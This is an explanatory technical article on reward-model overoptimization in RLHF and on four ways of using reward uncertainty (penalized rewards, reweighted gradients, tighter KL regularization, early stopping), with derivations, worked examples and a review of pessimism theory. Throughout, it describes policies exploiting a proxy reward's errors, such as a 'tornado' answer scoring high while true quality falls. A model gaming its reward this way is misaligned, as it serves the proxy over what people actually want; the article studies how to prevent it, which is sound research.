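# Using reward uncertainty in policy training: penalized rewards, reweighted gradients, tighter regularization and early stopping

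## Reward models, policy updates and overoptimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to build InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters.

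Reinforcement learning trains a language model to maximize a reward model's score, which only approximates the quality of a response. The reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, most of them between responses the language model gave before reinforcement learning began. As training changes the responses, at some point the score keeps rising while quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization. One family of remedies uses reward uncertainty, an estimate for each prompt and response of how wrong the score may be. With this estimate, a trainer can lower the reward of uncertain responses, reduce their weight in the gradient, regularize more strongly toward the starting model, or stop training.

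RLHF is now one part of a larger training process that also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Verifiable rewards suit tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Learned reward models are still used where no such check exists, as with style, and Lambert describes their signal as "at best a proxy objective".

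### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Write x for a prompt and y for a response. The policy π(y|x) is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses, and the reference policy π_ref is the same model before reinforcement learning. The reward model gives each prompt and response a single number r(x, y), the proxy reward. Trainers usually tie this number to human choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

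P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. A score gap of 1 means people should pick the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Training fits r by maximum likelihood. For each comparison, it lowers the loss −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one.

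Only the difference between two scores enters that loss. Adding any amount f(x) to every score for a prompt x leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of the scores. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, explains that the model's scores are generally not unique without an extra constraint. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that two reward functions differing only by such an f(x) also lead to the same optimal policy.

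Disagreement between reward models' raw scores can be a misleading measure of uncertainty. Suppose one model scores two responses to a prompt 1 and 2, and another scores them 4 and 5. The scores differ by 3 on each response, but both models imply the same preferences and the same optimal policies. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt removes the disagreement.

### The objective and its optimum

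Reinforcement learning does not maximize the proxy reward alone. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses that the policy itself generates. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The KL coefficient β sets how much each nat lowers the training objective. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

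This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, rewrite the objective for one prompt as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The term with Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is π_opt. Any constant f(x) cancels against Z(x), which is the invariance from the previous section again.

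If the reward model overrates one response by ε and scores a rival correctly, the optimal policy's odds of choosing the overrated response over the rival rise by a factor of exp(ε/β). An error of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 2.7 when β = 0.5 and by 148 when β = 0.1. A trainer can reduce the effect of this error by subtracting a penalty from r or by raising β.

### From the objective to an update

Nobody can compute π_opt directly for a language model, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. Training approaches it in steps instead: sample responses, score them, and nudge the policy's parameters. The standard estimator, as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write it, is the average over sampled responses of

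A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x)

The gradient ∇ log π(y|x) points in the direction that makes the response more likely. It is multiplied by the advantage A(x, y), which measures how much better the response scored than some baseline, such as the average score for the prompt. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Subtracting a baseline reduces noise in the update. It leaves the expected update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled response, because ∇ log π averages to zero under the policy.

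Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from the same paper, reuses each batch of samples for several gradient steps. It clips the ratio of new to old probabilities, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that moving a response's probability further in the same round doesn't improve the objective. Its baseline comes from a separately trained value model. Clipping discourages the policy from moving far from a recent version of itself. To keep the policy close to the reference policy as well, RLHF with PPO subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from the reward at each token.

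*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt (64 in the original experiments) and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. Many later implementations for reasoning tasks set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025). Because of the division, a group with scores 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 gets exactly the same advantages as a group with scores 5, 6, 7 and 8, so scoring errors of a hundredth of a point can affect an update as strongly as real differences do.

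Best-of-n sampling involves no training. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Experimenters like it because it takes little compute to study and because a formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, estimates its KL divergence from the reference policy. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound rather than the exact value. For a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when n is not too large and each single response is very improbable, as is usually the case for long text answers.

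### Measuring the fall with a gold reward

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of thousands of responses at many stages of training, and human labels at that scale cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimized policies against the proxies, with PPO or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score. Nearly all the PPO runs used a KL coefficient of zero; when the researchers added the penalty, it acted much like early stopping.

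In one example from their appendix, the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, and a 12-million-parameter proxy scored its answers. The highest-scoring of 10 answers was a sponge, and the highest-scoring of 100 was a tornado. Between the two, the proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000 samples, the proxy's top choice was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The experiment treats the gold reward as the true reward, but the gold model is itself a reward model and can also be wrong.

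Averaged over many prompts the curves are smooth. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward by

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

with R = 0 for the starting policy. (Their own letters are α and β; a and b avoid a clash with the KL coefficient.) They chose the best-of-n law on data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning law is less tidy, since its slope is infinite at the origin, and the researchers say it probably fails there. Across proxy sizes they could hold its a constant, so that b carried the whole effect: bigger reward models had a smaller b.

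As an invented example, let a = 0.6 and b = 0.25. The gold reward peaks where its derivative, a − b·log d − b, is zero. This happens at d = exp(a/b − 1) = exp(1.4), about 4.1, or 16 nats. The peak reward is b·d, about 1.01. The gold reward falls back to zero, its value before training, at d = exp(a/b), about 11.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.85 |
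| 4.1 | 16 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 121 | 0 |

The peak is sensitive to small changes in b. Lowering b to 0.20 moves the peak out to 55 nats and raises it to 1.48. A method that makes the reward harder to exploit should change the curve in this way, rather than only changing where training stops on the old curve.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy reward cannot by itself explain why the gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus such noise, and the gold reward is also normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy reward still raises the expected gold reward, by Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) per unit of proxy reward. With equal variances, the expected gold reward rises half as much as the proxy reward and never falls. For it to fall, the reward model's errors must be concentrated in the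 responses that optimization favors. The researchers attribute most of the fall to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the policy may keep lengthening its answers after extra length stops helping. An uncertainty estimate used as a penalty therefore has to be larger for the responses where these errors are concentrated, because a penalty of the same size for every response shifts all scores equally and does not change which responses the policy favors.

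The rise and fall also appears in other settings, but the exact formula has less support. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found it in methods that train the policy directly on preferences with no separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold reward. The law with log d fitted well, but a plain quadratic in d had about the same error, so the fit is little evidence for the logarithm in particular. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, still relies on the laws of Gao and colleagues for its quantitative account of overoptimization.

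Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but no clean scaling law emerged. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) offers one for an idealized model in which response qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution. In this model, the achievable gain grows like the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The sensible limit on KL divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons raises it by about 0.7 nats.

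The experiments tested how peak gold reward grows with the number of comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold reward. The plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the square root is not well established there, but growth in proportion to the data explained only 57% and is ruled out. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses by the exponential formula for π_opt, so it remains an open question whether PPO or GRPO follows the same law.

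### What makes two curves comparable

Experiments on reward uncertainty usually compare two overoptimization curves, one with the method and one without, and this comparison can easily mislead. For example, two training runs of equal length could both follow the earlier invented curve. The ordinary run reaches 64 nats and finishes at 0.64, while the modified run moves more slowly, reaches only 16 nats and finishes at 1.01. The modified run's final score is more than 50% higher, but the ordinary run also passed through 1.01 at 16 nats, so keeping that checkpoint would have given the same score.

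A fair comparison reports both the peak and the final gold reward. The peak shows whether a method reaches better policies, and the final value shows how well it protects a trainer who cannot see the peak. The final value matters because gold reward is not available outside the laboratory.

The baseline needs as much tuning as the new method, especially of its KL coefficient and learning rate. Gao and colleagues mostly kept default PPO settings and warn that other settings might show other trends. Both the reward models and the policies also need several random seeds, because the errors a policy exploits are specific to a particular reward model. Multiple seeds are especially important because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. In the invented example, every point from 9 to 30 nats is within 6% of the peak, and seed noise could easily hide a difference of that size.

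Both curves must also come from the same gold model, because gold scores have an arbitrary zero and scale. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted theirs so that the starting policy averaged zero and rescaled them to unit variance. Even then, the gold model may make some of the same errors as its proxies. Gao and colleagues name such correlation between reward models as a reason their synthetic results might not carry over to people.

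Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence from the reference policy should not be used to compare amounts of optimization across methods. Best-of-n stays close to the reference policy, with KL growing roughly as log n, whereas in PPO without a penalty it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. PPO thus needs far more KL for the same improvement and for the same decline. A policy can also accumulate KL from changes unrelated to reward, and a tiny, well-aimed change can alter its behavior while adding almost no KL. With proxy reward instead of KL on the horizontal axis, PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike, and PPO peaked at a higher gold score.

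That caution seems to apply almost fully to uncertainty methods, because they change the update and therefore how a run uses its KL. Plotting results against training steps and the original, unpenalized proxy reward, as well as KL, partly protects readers from misleading comparisons.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model's score can be uncertain because data are scarce (epistemic uncertainty) or because people disagree (aleatoric uncertainty). If no labeler ever compared answers written as tables, the score of such an answer is an extrapolation, and a few hundred comparisons might settle it. But if half of the labelers like a certain joke and half do not, ten thousand more labels would only confirm the split. Both kinds of uncertainty can lead to a predicted preference near 50%, so a single score is not enough to distinguish them.

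Scarce data looks like the main cause of overoptimization, since the reward model's worst errors are on responses that its training comparisons don't cover. Repeating the same comparisons doesn't make up for the shortage. Gao and colleagues found that four passes over 2,000 comparisons were no better than one, while a single pass over 8,000 gave a substantially better reward model. Disagreement among labelers needs more care, because penalizing it steers the policy away from responses that many people want, and more labeling won't remove the penalty.

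The two kinds of uncertainty interact, because noisy labels make a dataset less informative. Aouad and colleagues redrew their labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. Peak gold reward still grew in the same slow way with more comparisons, though the fit was looser, and they suspect that averaging out the noise takes extra data. Their noise is mild, however, because it scatters around one gold score, while real disagreement may leave no single score to recover.

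Trainers can estimate a reward model's uncertainty in several ways. An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same preferences from different starting points, and the spread of their scores for a response measures the uncertainty. A Bayesian last layer keeps one network but replaces the weights of its final linear layer with a probability distribution, which gives each score a variance that is larger for responses unlike those in the training data. A reward model with quantile outputs predicts several points of a distribution of scores, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and the gap between them measures the uncertainty. Quantile models belong to a wider class of models that assign each response a distribution of quality. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case of this class.

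Ensembles and Bayesian last layers are meant to capture uncertainty from limited training data, while a predicted distribution of scores mostly reflects disagreement in the labels. Any of these uncertainty estimates can be small where the reward model is wrong.

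## Four places where uncertainty can enter an update

Suppose a trainer has an estimate σ(x, y) of the standard deviation of the reward model's error on each response, and suppose for now that the estimate is good. There are four places to use it. With a KL penalty, one update moves the policy's parameters along the average, over sampled responses, of

[ w · (r − b) − β · log(π/π_ref) ] · ∇ log π

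Here r is the proxy reward, b is the baseline and w is a weight that equals 1 in ordinary training. Training repeats the update T times. The trainer can lower the reward r, shrink the weight w, raise the KL coefficient β or reduce the number of steps T.

Because ∇ log π averages to zero under the policy, the updates cancel out once the bracket has the same value for every response. The policy that meets this condition is the target of training.

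The formula assumes that the code computes the KL penalty correctly, but much code computes it incorrectly. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of implementing it. Subtracting β · log(π/π_ref) from the reward gives the right gradient on average. Putting the same log-ratio in the loss and differentiating it gives a gradient that averages to zero, so β has no systematic effect, and some runs with this version became unstable. GRPO puts a different estimate of the KL divergence in the loss. That version trained stably in the paper's experiments, but its gradient is not the gradient of the stated penalty. A trainer who plans to raise β where the reward is uncertain should first check which version the code uses.

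### The rules

**Subtraction** lowers the reward of each response by an amount that grows with its variance:

r → r − σ²/(2β)

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for normally distributed reward errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tests a method of the same form on language models. This method, uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO), subtracts λ times the variance of an ensemble's scores, and the trainer chooses λ by hand. The same paper also tests worst-case optimization (WCO), which uses the ensemble's lowest score instead.

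**Shrinking** reduces the weight of each uncertain response:

w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance of the true rewards across responses. The weight is close to 1 for a reliable score and close to 0 for a very uncertain one. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, multiply GRPO's advantages by a reliability weight of this form. If the baseline stays fixed at some value m, the target is the same as if the trainer had replaced the reward by m + w · (r − m), which pulls each uncertain score towards m. With a baseline that moves during training, the two are no longer identical.

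**Tethering** gives each response its own KL coefficient, βσ², so that the policy can move far from the reference policy only where the reward is reliable. The target is

π = π_ref · exp((r − ν)/(βσ²))

with ν chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, use a variance-weighted log-ratio of this kind in PPO. The formula holds when the weighted log-ratio sits inside the reward. A cruder alternative raises β by the same factor for every response.

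**Stopping** uses uncertainty to choose T. One simple rule keeps the last checkpoint at which the average variance of the policy's own responses is still below a limit c:

T = the last step with E[σ²] ≤ c

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) models one GRPO update as multiplying each response's probability by exp(ηr) and then rescaling, where η is an effective step size. With no KL penalty, T such steps lead to a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(ηTr), which is also the optimum for a uniform KL coefficient of 1/(ηT). In this model, taking fewer steps therefore has the same effect as using a larger KL coefficient. Stopping rules don't have to use reward uncertainty. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a scheduler that monitors scores on outside evaluations, so far only in simulation.

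### Four responses

In this example, a prompt has four possible responses: an essay, a dialogue, a one-liner and a poem. The reference policy gives each a probability of 1/4, and β = 1. The reward model's training comparisons included many essays and one-liners, but hardly any dialogues or poems.

| Response | Estimated reward | Standard deviation | True reward if misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
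| Dialogue | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| One-liner | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Poem | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The last column describes a world in which the reward model has misjudged both uncertain responses. The dialogue is 1.5 standard deviations worse than its score, and the poem is one standard deviation better. Errors of this size are ordinary given the stated uncertainty. In the other world to consider, all four estimates are exactly right.

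Shrinking uses τ² = 1 and a fixed baseline of 0.5, the average estimated reward under the reference policy. This gives weights of 0.8 for the essay and the one-liner and 0.2 for the dialogue and the poem. For stopping, let η = 0.1 and limit the average variance to c = 2.4. The average variance starts at 2.13, reaches 2.34 after five steps and passes the limit at the sixth, so training ends after five steps instead of ten. This gives the same policy as doubling β for every response.

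| Rule | Essay | Dialogue | One-liner | Poem | KL (nats) | True reward if misjudged | True reward if estimates right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | .25 | .25 | .25 | .25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Plain training | .24 | .64 | .09 | .03 | 0.44 | −0.37 | 1.49 |
| Subtraction | .55 | .23 | .20 | .01 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Shrinking | .35 | .32 | .16 | .17 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
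| β doubled, or half the steps | .28 | .46 | .17 | .10 | 0.14 | −0.08 | 1.08 |
| Tethering | .50 | .34 | .01 | .16 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 1.01 |

Plain training puts 64% of its probability on the dialogue. If the dialogue is as good as the reward model estimates, this is the best policy in the table by a wide margin. If the estimate is wrong, plain training does worse than no training. All the cautious rules lose less when the estimates are wrong and gain less when they are right. Subtraction, for instance, earns 0.49 less than plain training when the estimates are right and 0.71 more when they are wrong, so its average true reward is higher if the probability that they are wrong is above about 41%.

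Some of this caution comes simply from staying closer to the reference policy. Shrinking moves the policy by only 0.06 nats, against 0.44 for plain training, and a policy that hardly moves can't lose much. Subtraction can be compared with plain training at nearly the same distance (0.34 nats) by using a uniform KL coefficient of about 1.18. That policy scores −0.29 in the misjudged world, where subtraction scores 0.33, so subtraction's advantage there comes almost entirely from which responses it favors. In the other world subtraction does worse, scoring 1.00 against 1.39 for the uniform coefficient.

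Doubling β leaves the dialogue on top, at 46%. A uniform coefficient can flatten the policy, but it can't change how the policy ranks equally likely responses, because it doesn't depend on which scores are unreliable. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same objection in general terms, calling KL regularization "a last-resort hedge" that limits how far the policy moves but does not repair the proxy reward. Early stopping has the same limitation, because even when uncertainty is used to choose the stopping point, the final policy still follows the uncorrected scores.

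### Pushing down and pulling back

Subtraction lowers the dialogue's probability from 64% to 23%, below the 25% it had before training, even though the reward model gave the dialogue its highest score. Shrinking and tethering lower the probability to 32% and 34%, which is still above where it started.

The difference grows with the uncertainty. If the dialogue's standard deviation rises from 2 to 3, subtraction lowers its probability to 2%, while shrinking and tethering both leave it at 29%. As uncertainty increases further, subtraction drives the probability toward zero. Tethering drives it toward exactly the reference probability, because an infinite KL coefficient allows no movement. Shrinking moves the reward toward 0.5, which brings the probability to roughly the reference value if 0.5 is a typical reward for the prompt. Subtraction therefore counts uncertainty about a response against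 it, while the other two methods fall back on the reference policy.

Which is better depends on how much we can trust the reference policy. Returning strange responses to their probability under the reference policy is safe if that probability is tiny, but if the reference policy produces them often, only subtraction removes them.

The same difference appears with the poem, which has the lowest estimated reward of the four. Plain training leaves it at 3%. Subtraction lowers its reward by another 2 points and leaves it at 1%. Shrinking and tethering raise it to 17% and 16%, because they treat a low score from an unreliable judge as weak evidence too.

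Protecting the poem helps if its score is wrong and it is as good as the essay. It also keeps the poem in the samples, so a trainer who collects new comparisons during training may discover the mistake. But if the score is right, the policy now gives its worst response about one time in six. That may be tolerable for a poem, but it would not be for a response whose score is uncertain because the response might be harmful. Subtraction is the better default in that case.

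Tethering also lowers the one-liner's probability to 1%, even though its score is quite reliable and only one point below the essay's. This happens because a variance of 0.25 cuts the KL coefficient there to a quarter of its original value. Tethering as defined above tightens regularization on uncertain responses and loosens it on reliable ones, and much of the benefit in this example comes from the loosening. If the trainer never lets the coefficient fall below β, the four probabilities become .35, .35, .13 and .17, and the true reward in the misjudged world drops from 0.32 to 0.17, below the reference policy's 0.25. The loosening also makes the rule sensitive to the units of the reward, since rescaling all rewards changes which variances count as small.

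### Changing the aim and changing the speed

A weight on the gradient can change the policy that training aims for, depending on which terms it multiplies. In the update at the start, w multiplies the reward term but not the KL penalty. GRPO with a KL term works the same way, so Pan and colleagues' weights change the target policy. Even a constant weight changes it. For example, setting w = 1/2 for every response halves the reward term and leaves the penalty unchanged, which gives the same target as doubling β.

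In PPO for language models, the penalty is usually already part of the reward, as in Coste et al. A weight on the advantage then scales both the reward and the penalty, so the target doesn't change.

In the example, the penalized reward r − β · log(π/π_ref) is 1.05 for all four responses at the plain optimum. The penalty on the dialogue's larger log-ratio, for instance, exactly offsets its higher reward. The policy's average penalized reward is therefore also 1.05, and with that average as the baseline, every advantage is zero. Multiplying zero by a reliability weight still gives zero, so the weights change only the route and speed of training, and the target remains the policy that puts 64% on the dialogue.

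The route to convergence can still matter. At the first step, the plain advantages are 0.5 for the essay and 1.5 for the dialogue. The reliability weights turn these into 0.4 and 0.3, so the essay rises faster at first. Stopping early keeps some of this protection, but all of it is lost by convergence. A benefit measured in an experiment that weights the whole advantage may therefore disappear with more steps, and checking whether it lasts requires a curve over the full run.

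Subtracting an uncertainty penalty changes the target under either structure, because it changes the reward. Tighter regularization also changes the target, if the code implements the regularization penalty correctly. Early stopping keeps the same target but ends training before the policy reaches it.

Some of these conclusions change when β is set to zero, as it is in many GRPO implementations for reasoning tasks. A constant weight of 1/2 then only halves the speed, because there is no penalty to balance the reward against, and tethering has no penalty to scale. The formula σ²/(2β) is undefined, so anyone who wants to use subtraction has to choose the multiplier by hand, as in UWO.

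### Worst case or best estimate

Subtraction, unlike shrinking, accounts for how bad a response might plausibly be. Hahami and colleagues derive its formula by imagining an adversary who can replace the believed distribution of a response's reward with a worse one, subject to a penalty that grows with the distance between the two. The reward left after the adversary's best move is r − σ²/(2β). If the amount subtracted is large enough, the lowered reward is also a lower bound on the true reward, and the method's guarantees rest on this bound.

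Shrinking estimates the most likely true reward. Suppose true rewards for the prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1, and the reward model adds independent noise with variance σ². Bayes' rule then gives 0.5 + (r − 0.5)/(1 + σ²) as both the most likely and the average true reward. This is the shrunken reward in the example, which is 0.9 for the essay, 0.8 for the dialogue, 0.1 for the one-liner and 0.2 for the poem. Shrinking removes the dialogue's lead over the essay without assuming a worst case.

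Shrinking corrects for a selection effect. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler analyzed decisions made by ranking options on noisy estimates of their value. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the top-ranked option tends to be one whose error was positive. An essay on their work, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, calculates that when all options are worth the same, the best of three looks better than it is by about 0.85 standard deviations of the noise, and the best of thirty by about two. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior and rank the options by the resulting averages. Policy training selects among vastly more than thirty responses, though their errors are far from independent.

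Shrinking and subtraction each score highest on their own objective. If the prior is right, the expected value of the training objective (true reward minus KL) is 0.56 for shrinking, 0.36 for subtraction and 0.30 for plain training. The untrained reference policy gets 0.50, so by this standard both subtraction and plain training are worse than not training at all. If the subtracted reward replaces the true one, subtraction comes first at 0.08, followed by shrinking at −0.29 and plain training at −0.34. These scores show that the choice of rule matters a lot, but they aren't evidence for either rule, because each is by construction the optimum of its own objective.

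The case for shrinking assumes that r is a raw measurement, scattered evenly around the truth. If r is the mean of a Bayesian posterior, it has already been shrunk, and shrinking it again would discard real information. A trainer who cares only about expected reward can use such an r uncorrected and ignore its variance. Ensemble means fall somewhere between the two cases, because regularization during training pulls them towards typical values, but nobody has calibrated the pull to match σ. Evenly scattered noise gives no reason to subtract a penalty when the goal is to maximize expected reward. Subtraction makes sense only if the trainer is averse to bad outcomes or suspects that r is too high specifically where σ is large.

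Worst-case reasoning does not always favor subtraction either. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner who has to choose one option using a fixed dataset. Its rules score each option by its average observed reward plus α/√n, where n is the option's number of observations. A negative α is pessimistic, like subtraction, and a positive α is optimistic. For a range of α on both sides of zero, the worst-case regret, meaning the gap between the chosen option and the best one, stays within a logarithmic factor of the best that any method can achieve. This result therefore gives a trainer who wants to minimize worst-case regret no reason to prefer subtraction to plain training or to a bonus for uncertainty.

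Pessimism does well if the data cover at least one good option thoroughly, while optimism needs thorough coverage of all the bad options, so that any unexplored option must be good. Xiao and colleagues point out that the second condition is much harder to satisfy. They also show that pessimism is optimal under a modified criterion that compares regret with how hard it is to estimate the best option's value.

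Preference data for language models look more like the first situation. The comparisons usually include some decent answers to common prompts but can't include every way of writing a bad one. This seems a better argument for subtraction than appealing to the worst case alone, although it is weaker for prompts where the reference policy rarely produces a good answer.

A third aim of tethering is to avoid ending up worse than the reference policy. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with three options whose estimated rewards are noisy. Over 1,000 random draws of the estimates, a policy that ignored the variances did worse than the reference policy 39% of the time, while one that used them did worse 0.15% of the time. They describe the choice as a trade-off between risk and reward, since the policy that ignores the variances can earn more when the estimates are close to the truth. Their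 simulation also gave the other policy the exact variances, which are not available when training a language model.

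## Subtracting uncertainty from the reward: the theory

Pessimistic training replaces the proxy reward r with a lower-confidence-bound reward r − b, where b(x, y) is a margin meant to cover the reward model's error on response y to prompt x (in the previous section, b was the baseline). If the margin covers the error everywhere, a short proof gives a bound on how much the trained policy can lose.

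### The guarantee in three lines

Let r* be the true reward, and suppose that |r* − r| ≤ b for every prompt and response. Write J*(π) for a policy's average true reward minus its KL penalty, and J₋(π) for the same quantity with r − b in place of r*. Let π̂ be the policy that maximizes J₋, and let π be any policy we want to compare it with. Then:

J*(π̂) ≥ J₋(π̂), because r* is never below r − b

J₋(π̂) ≥ J₋(π), because π̂ maximizes J₋

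J₋(π) ≥ J*(π) − 2·E_π[b], because r − b is never more than 2b below r*

So π̂ falls short of π by at most 2·E_π[b], twice the comparison policy's average margin. Margins on responses that π never gives do not affect this limit, however large they are. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) likewise attributes the shortfall only to how far the lowered reward underestimates the comparison policy.

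Plain maximization has no such protection. If π̃ maximizes the uncorrected estimate, its shortfall against π is at most

E_π[r* − r] + E_π̃[r − r*]

The second term is the average overestimate on the responses that training selected, and training selects responses with high estimates. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) proved a bound of this kind for maximizing a proxy and showed that it is tight. Underestimates do little harm as long as the proxy scores one good option about right, but a single large overestimate of any option can lead to a bad choice.

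For example, suppose each estimate is an average of human ratings, each rating has a standard deviation of 1, and there is no KL penalty. One response has a true reward of 1 and 100 ratings. A thousand others have a true reward of 0 and one rating each. The highest estimate among the thousand will be about 3.2, so plain maximization picks that response and gets a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

Margins of 4.06 standard errors cover all 1,001 errors at once with 95% probability. The margin is 0.41 for the good response and 4.06 for each of the others. Subtracting these margins leaves the good response with a score near 0.6 and the highest-scoring of the others with about −0.8, so the pessimistic rule selects the good response. The guarantee limits the loss to 0.81.

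The limit can be very loose, though. In the four-response example from the previous section, margins of 1.5 standard deviations just cover the errors in the misjudged world. The pessimistic policy there falls 0.50 short of the best possible policy, while the guaranteed limit is 3.54. Plain training falls 1.34 short, and its limit is 4.04 if we use the same margins in place of the errors. The two limits are close with only four responses, but they differ much more when training can search through many poorly known responses.

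### From offline reinforcement learning to preferences

The idea of subtracting uncertainty from the reward comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try out new actions. RLHF samples new responses throughout training but usually collects no new human judgments of them, so the reward model's data is also fixed.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved the guarantee for decisions with many steps, where the margins add up along the optimal policy's path. A language model's response, treated as one action, is the single-step case. Maximizing without the penalty adds an extra term that they call "spurious correlation", which is the optimizer's curse described earlier. Their penalty is the bonus that exploration algorithms add for uncertain actions, with its sign flipped.

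Their general theorem assumes very little about how the data were collected, but it requires margins that hold for all states and actions at once. To construct such margins, they assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The margin is then proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where φ is the feature vector of an action and the matrix Λ sums the outer products of the feature vectors in the dataset. The margin is larger in directions that appear less often in the data. In this linear setting, no method can improve on the pessimistic one by more than factors of the number of features and steps.

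Buckman and colleagues also argue that most real tasks have an enormous number of bad policies and only a few good ones, and that the data provide little information about most policies. An overestimated policy is then probably a bad one. This seems to strengthen the case for subtraction, because Xiao and colleagues' result on worst-case regret, described earlier, gives no reason to prefer pessimism without an assumption like this. Pessimism still has a drawback when the assumption fails. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the resulting policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high.

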